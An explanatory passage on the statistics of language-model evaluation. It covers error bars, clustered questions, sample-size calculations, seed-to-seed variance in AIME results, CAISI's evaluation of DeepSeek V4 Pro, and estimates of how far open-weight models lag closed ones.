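A year later Meta kept its human-evaluation prompts from the teams building the models, so that they couldn't tune for them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a mix of 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts, with separate win rates for each capability. On nearly all capabilities, the results against GPT-4 were within the margin of error. This alone doesn't show parity, because a small test has a wide margin and can put almost any two models within it. Showing parity requires the whole confidence interval for the win rate to lie close to 50%, as Llama 2's did.

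### Paired differences and clustered questions

The Llama 3 report also gave confidence intervals for several benchmark scores, which was still rare. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complained that developers usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller, who works at Anthropic, proposed several methods that other sciences already used.

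One is to compare two models question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores, and much of that bad luck cancels out in the difference. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' results across questions. Suppose model A answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 66%. Their standard errors are about 1.45 and 1.50 points. If they answered different questions, r would be zero and the interval for A's lead would run from −0.1 to 8.1 points, so the lead could be chance. If they answered the same questions and r is 0.5, the interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9 points, and A is almost certainly better. This extra precision requires no additional testing, but readers can calculate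 the narrower interval only if the developer publishes r or the results for each question.

Another correction, for clustered questions, usually widens the intervals. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so clustered questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 if the questions were independent and 1.34 after allowing for clusters, which made DROP about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. Miller judged the Llama 3 report's intervals for reading tests too narrow because the report had ignored clustering.

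The three ratings of each Llama 2 prompt also form a cluster, so Meta's roughly 12,000 ratings provide much less information than ratings of 12,000 different prompts would.

Part of the noise in a score comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where the questions' difficulty is spread evenly, averaging even an unlimited number of answers removes only two thirds of the variance.

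### How many comparisons are enough

Evaluators can also calculate how many questions they need before they run a test. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose an open model would win 55% of its decided comparisons with ChatGPT in the long run, and its developers want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²

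The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For closely matched models, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, and δ, the distance from an even score, is 0.05 here. The developers therefore need about 785 comparisons that don't end in a tie, which takes about 1,150 prompts if ties are as common as in Meta's evaluation.

The same formula gives the smallest win rate that a test of a given size can reliably tell from 50%.

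| Test | Decided comparisons | Win rate detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna questions, if none are tied | 80 | 65.7% |
| Alpaca's blind test | 179 | 60.5% |
| Worked example | 785 | 55.0% |
| Llama 2 against ChatGPT | about 2,740 | 52.7% |

With 80 questions, a model whose true win rate was 55% would get a statistically significant result only about one time in seven. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions were just enough to detect a difference of this size.

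For benchmarks with an answer key, Miller calculated, as an example, that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions. Miller therefore recommended that new tests contain at least 1,000. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest reliably detectable difference was 13.2 points if each model answered each question once and 7.5 points if it answered ten times.

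Many newer tests are small because only experts can write or grade the questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists several, including MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath, with around 300 problems. An older dataset of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million.

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable on small tests, most obviously when a model gets every question right. With 20 correct answers out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian calculation. Both give a lower limit of about 84% in this example. In their simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

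This correction matters less for scores near 50%. Vicuna had 36 successes out of 80 against ChatGPT, which gives a Wilson interval of 35% to 56%, almost the same as the ordinary interval. The statistics available in March 2023 were therefore enough to show that the test could establish little.

### Rerunning thirty-question contests

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many groups tried to improve small reasoning models with further reinforcement learning. They often measured success on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) tested nine open models 20 times each on AIME and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random word choices. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points,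 so two runs of the same model could differ by enough to look like a large improvement.

The researchers then retested published models under the same conditions and averaged ten runs on each AIME exam. The first model in the table is the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, and the others are versions of it with further reinforcement learning. Scores are in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

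| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert's team found no significant improvement in Open-RS, STILL-3 or Light-R1. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 exam but not significantly on the newer one, which suggests that its developers had tuned it too closely to the older problems. Of the models trained in this way, only DeepScaleR showed significant gains across the tests.

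Other published results held up when rerun. DeepSeek had reported 28.9% for its 1.5B model on AIME 2024, averaged over 64 answers to each problem, and the rerun gave 28.7%. Training on a stronger model's reasoning also produced gains that carried over to new problems. OpenThinker-7B, trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for an instruction-tuned model of the same size.

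Random seeds were only one source of variation. Running the same model on different computers changed AIME scores by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, changed scores by up to 15 points. A low limit on answer length also lowered scores, because a model that ran out of space before its final answer got no credit.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommended at least ten runs on tests this small, with the temperature tuned separately for each model. Tuning makes the comparison fairer to models that need unusual settings, but if a developer picks the temperature with the best test score, luck will inflate that score somewhat. More runs also cannot show how a model would do on a different set of 30 problems. The researchers' use of the 2025 exam was a better check on that.

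Some tests of products built on language models also still use small samples. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) ran 30 cases for each of three kinds of task. In one, a model had to answer questions from supplied documents, with citations. Adding general-purpose rules to the prompt cut the number of passes on this task from 26 to 9. Thirty cases are enough to detect a drop that large, but a drop from 26 to 23 could easily be due to chance. Commey suggests at least 100 examples even for an early product, which still leaves a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on a score of 80%.

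### Tasks that a program can check

Mathematics contests became popular as evaluations partly because a program can compare the final answer with a key. In other evaluations, a model must now write software that passes a set of tests, or break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Many of these are agent tasks, in which the model works through a long series of steps with tools such as a command line. Such evaluations give no credit for style, which had misled the crowd workers and model judges of 2023.

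Two equally good models can get different published scores, though, because results depend heavily on the setup around the model. An agent needs a scaffold, which is the program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. It also needs a token budget, which limits how much text it may produce. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tends to get lower scores on it than other evaluators do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* attributes this to likely differences in system prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. CAISI's own budget was 500,000 tokens per task, by a weighted count.

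Fixed tests also stop being useful quickly. On three mathematics contests in the same evaluation, all four models scored between 90% and 100%, so the scores barely distinguished them. Checking answers with a program also does not show whether a person would have found the explanation clear or useful, which the chat comparisons of 2023 had tried to measure.

### DeepSeek V4 and the tests its developer left out

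Developers of open models now usually publish a table of benchmark scores alongside those of leading proprietary models, instead of stating parity as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in 2026, it reported scores roughly level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI tested V4 in April and concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

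Both results can be correct, because they come from different tests. The table shows part of CAISI's results, in percent.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79 | 74 | −5 |
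| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 63 | 46 | −17 |

V4 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on the first four tests and fell well behind on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI keeps PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 private, so V4's developers could not have trained on those questions. Contamination may therefore have raised V4's scores on the public tests. But the last three tests also demand different skills, and V4 may be weaker at them.

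To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, then predicts success with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating the task as the model's opponent. Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% interval of just under 30 points either way. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

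The overall score depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in the V4 results, so those two tests probably account for about two fifths of V4's score. V4 did badly on both, and the estimated gap would shrink if mathematics and science had more weight.

CAISI also has a political role. According to NIST, the government's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and to assess "adversary AI systems". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covered an earlier open model, also found that the best Chinese model of its time was behind the US leaders. To guard against bias in the V4 evaluation, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the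 model correctly. But outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI about what it measures.

### The gap in months

Because all the leading models improve, evaluators now usually express the gap between open and closed models as time. They look for the first public closed model that reached an open model's score. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that this measures the lag at one level of capability, while the best closed model may be much further ahead.

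*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate, based on an index from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grew over the following month only because time passed without a better open model appearing, so any estimate of this kind depends on its date.

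A claim of parity also depends on which rival the developer chooses. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. Moonshot could fairly claim to have caught up with a leading proprietary model, but by December Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's list with 368 points.

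The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average gap since January at four months, up from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three. Expressing the gap in months makes it easy to understand but can hide how uncertain it is. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores fall within Kimi's interval, so a small error in Kimi's score could change the estimated gap by several months.

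The lag seems to be longer in computer security. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on Epoch AI's security index.

| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Gap |
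|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (CAISI) | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | June 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Best open models, security | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 months |

Some estimates rest on little data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a furniture assembly test that uses 60 photos from three building projects. Because photos of the same project are related, the test may be little more precise than one with a handful of independent questions.

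*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to measuring several years of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period. According to the paper, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that people pay Anthropic for. In Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. If the paper is right, open models became much more useful between those two releases, although the lag shrank by only 35 days.

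### What developers and testers report

Formal guidelines now call for the information that was missing in 2023. A conference checklist reprinted in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) includes questions on whether a paper gives error bars and how they were calculated. Much the same wording appears in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). In medicine, *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) tells researchers to calculate the required number of cases before comparing systems, and warns that a large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

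Practice is less consistent. Hochlehnert's team listed the settings that the developers of 21 open reasoning models used for AIME 2024. For twelve models, the developers averaged the scores of at least ten answers per problem. For eight, they used five or fewer answers, including three models with only one, and for the remaining model they gave no number. Most allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, but three models had a limit of about 3,000. The developers also used at least seven different programs to run the test, and DeepSeek did not name its program.

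Averaging many answers was not enough to make a result reproducible. The Open-RS developers averaged 32 per problem, more than most, and their gains still disappeared in the rerun. Others reproduced DeepSeek's scores despite its omission. Reporting the settings mainly helps outsiders find out why two results differ.

CAISI's evaluation of V4 is more complete than most of the 2023 announcements. It includes token budgets, a description of the scaffold and intervals for the combined scores, but no intervals for the individual benchmark scores. The one-point difference between V4 and Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond amounts to about two questions out of 198. FrontierScience includes open-ended research problems, and CAISI does not say who or what graded them, although the choice of a model judge can change the result.

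In a change of timing, Moonshot announced its two large releases of 2026 before their weights were available. It announced Kimi K3 on 17 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026). It announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later. During those 12 days, the public had scores for an "open" model that nobody could download. Unlike in 2023, some of the first scores came from outsiders. Artificial Analysis published results for K3.1 Pro around its announcement, and two governments had tested K3 before its weights were due.

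### Safety testing

The filter on Alpaca's demo didn't cover copies of the model that people trained themselves. Meta did much more safety work on Llama 2. It had people rate the safety of the model's answers, hired or assigned testers to provoke harmful ones, and tracked the model's progress with 1,586 safety prompts. It also estimated that about 0.2% of the documents in the training data were toxic, and left them in so that the model would be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Meta told developers to add safety training before using the base models.

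By 2026, governments were testing some open models for dangerous abilities. On 23 July the UK and US institutes published their results for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether it can write a complete attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the success rates with 95% intervals. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

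This kind of test measures what a model can do when it attempts a task. Refusals matter less for open models because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, so the days between a model's announcement and the release of its weights are the last chance for a test to affect the decision to release them. The institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline.
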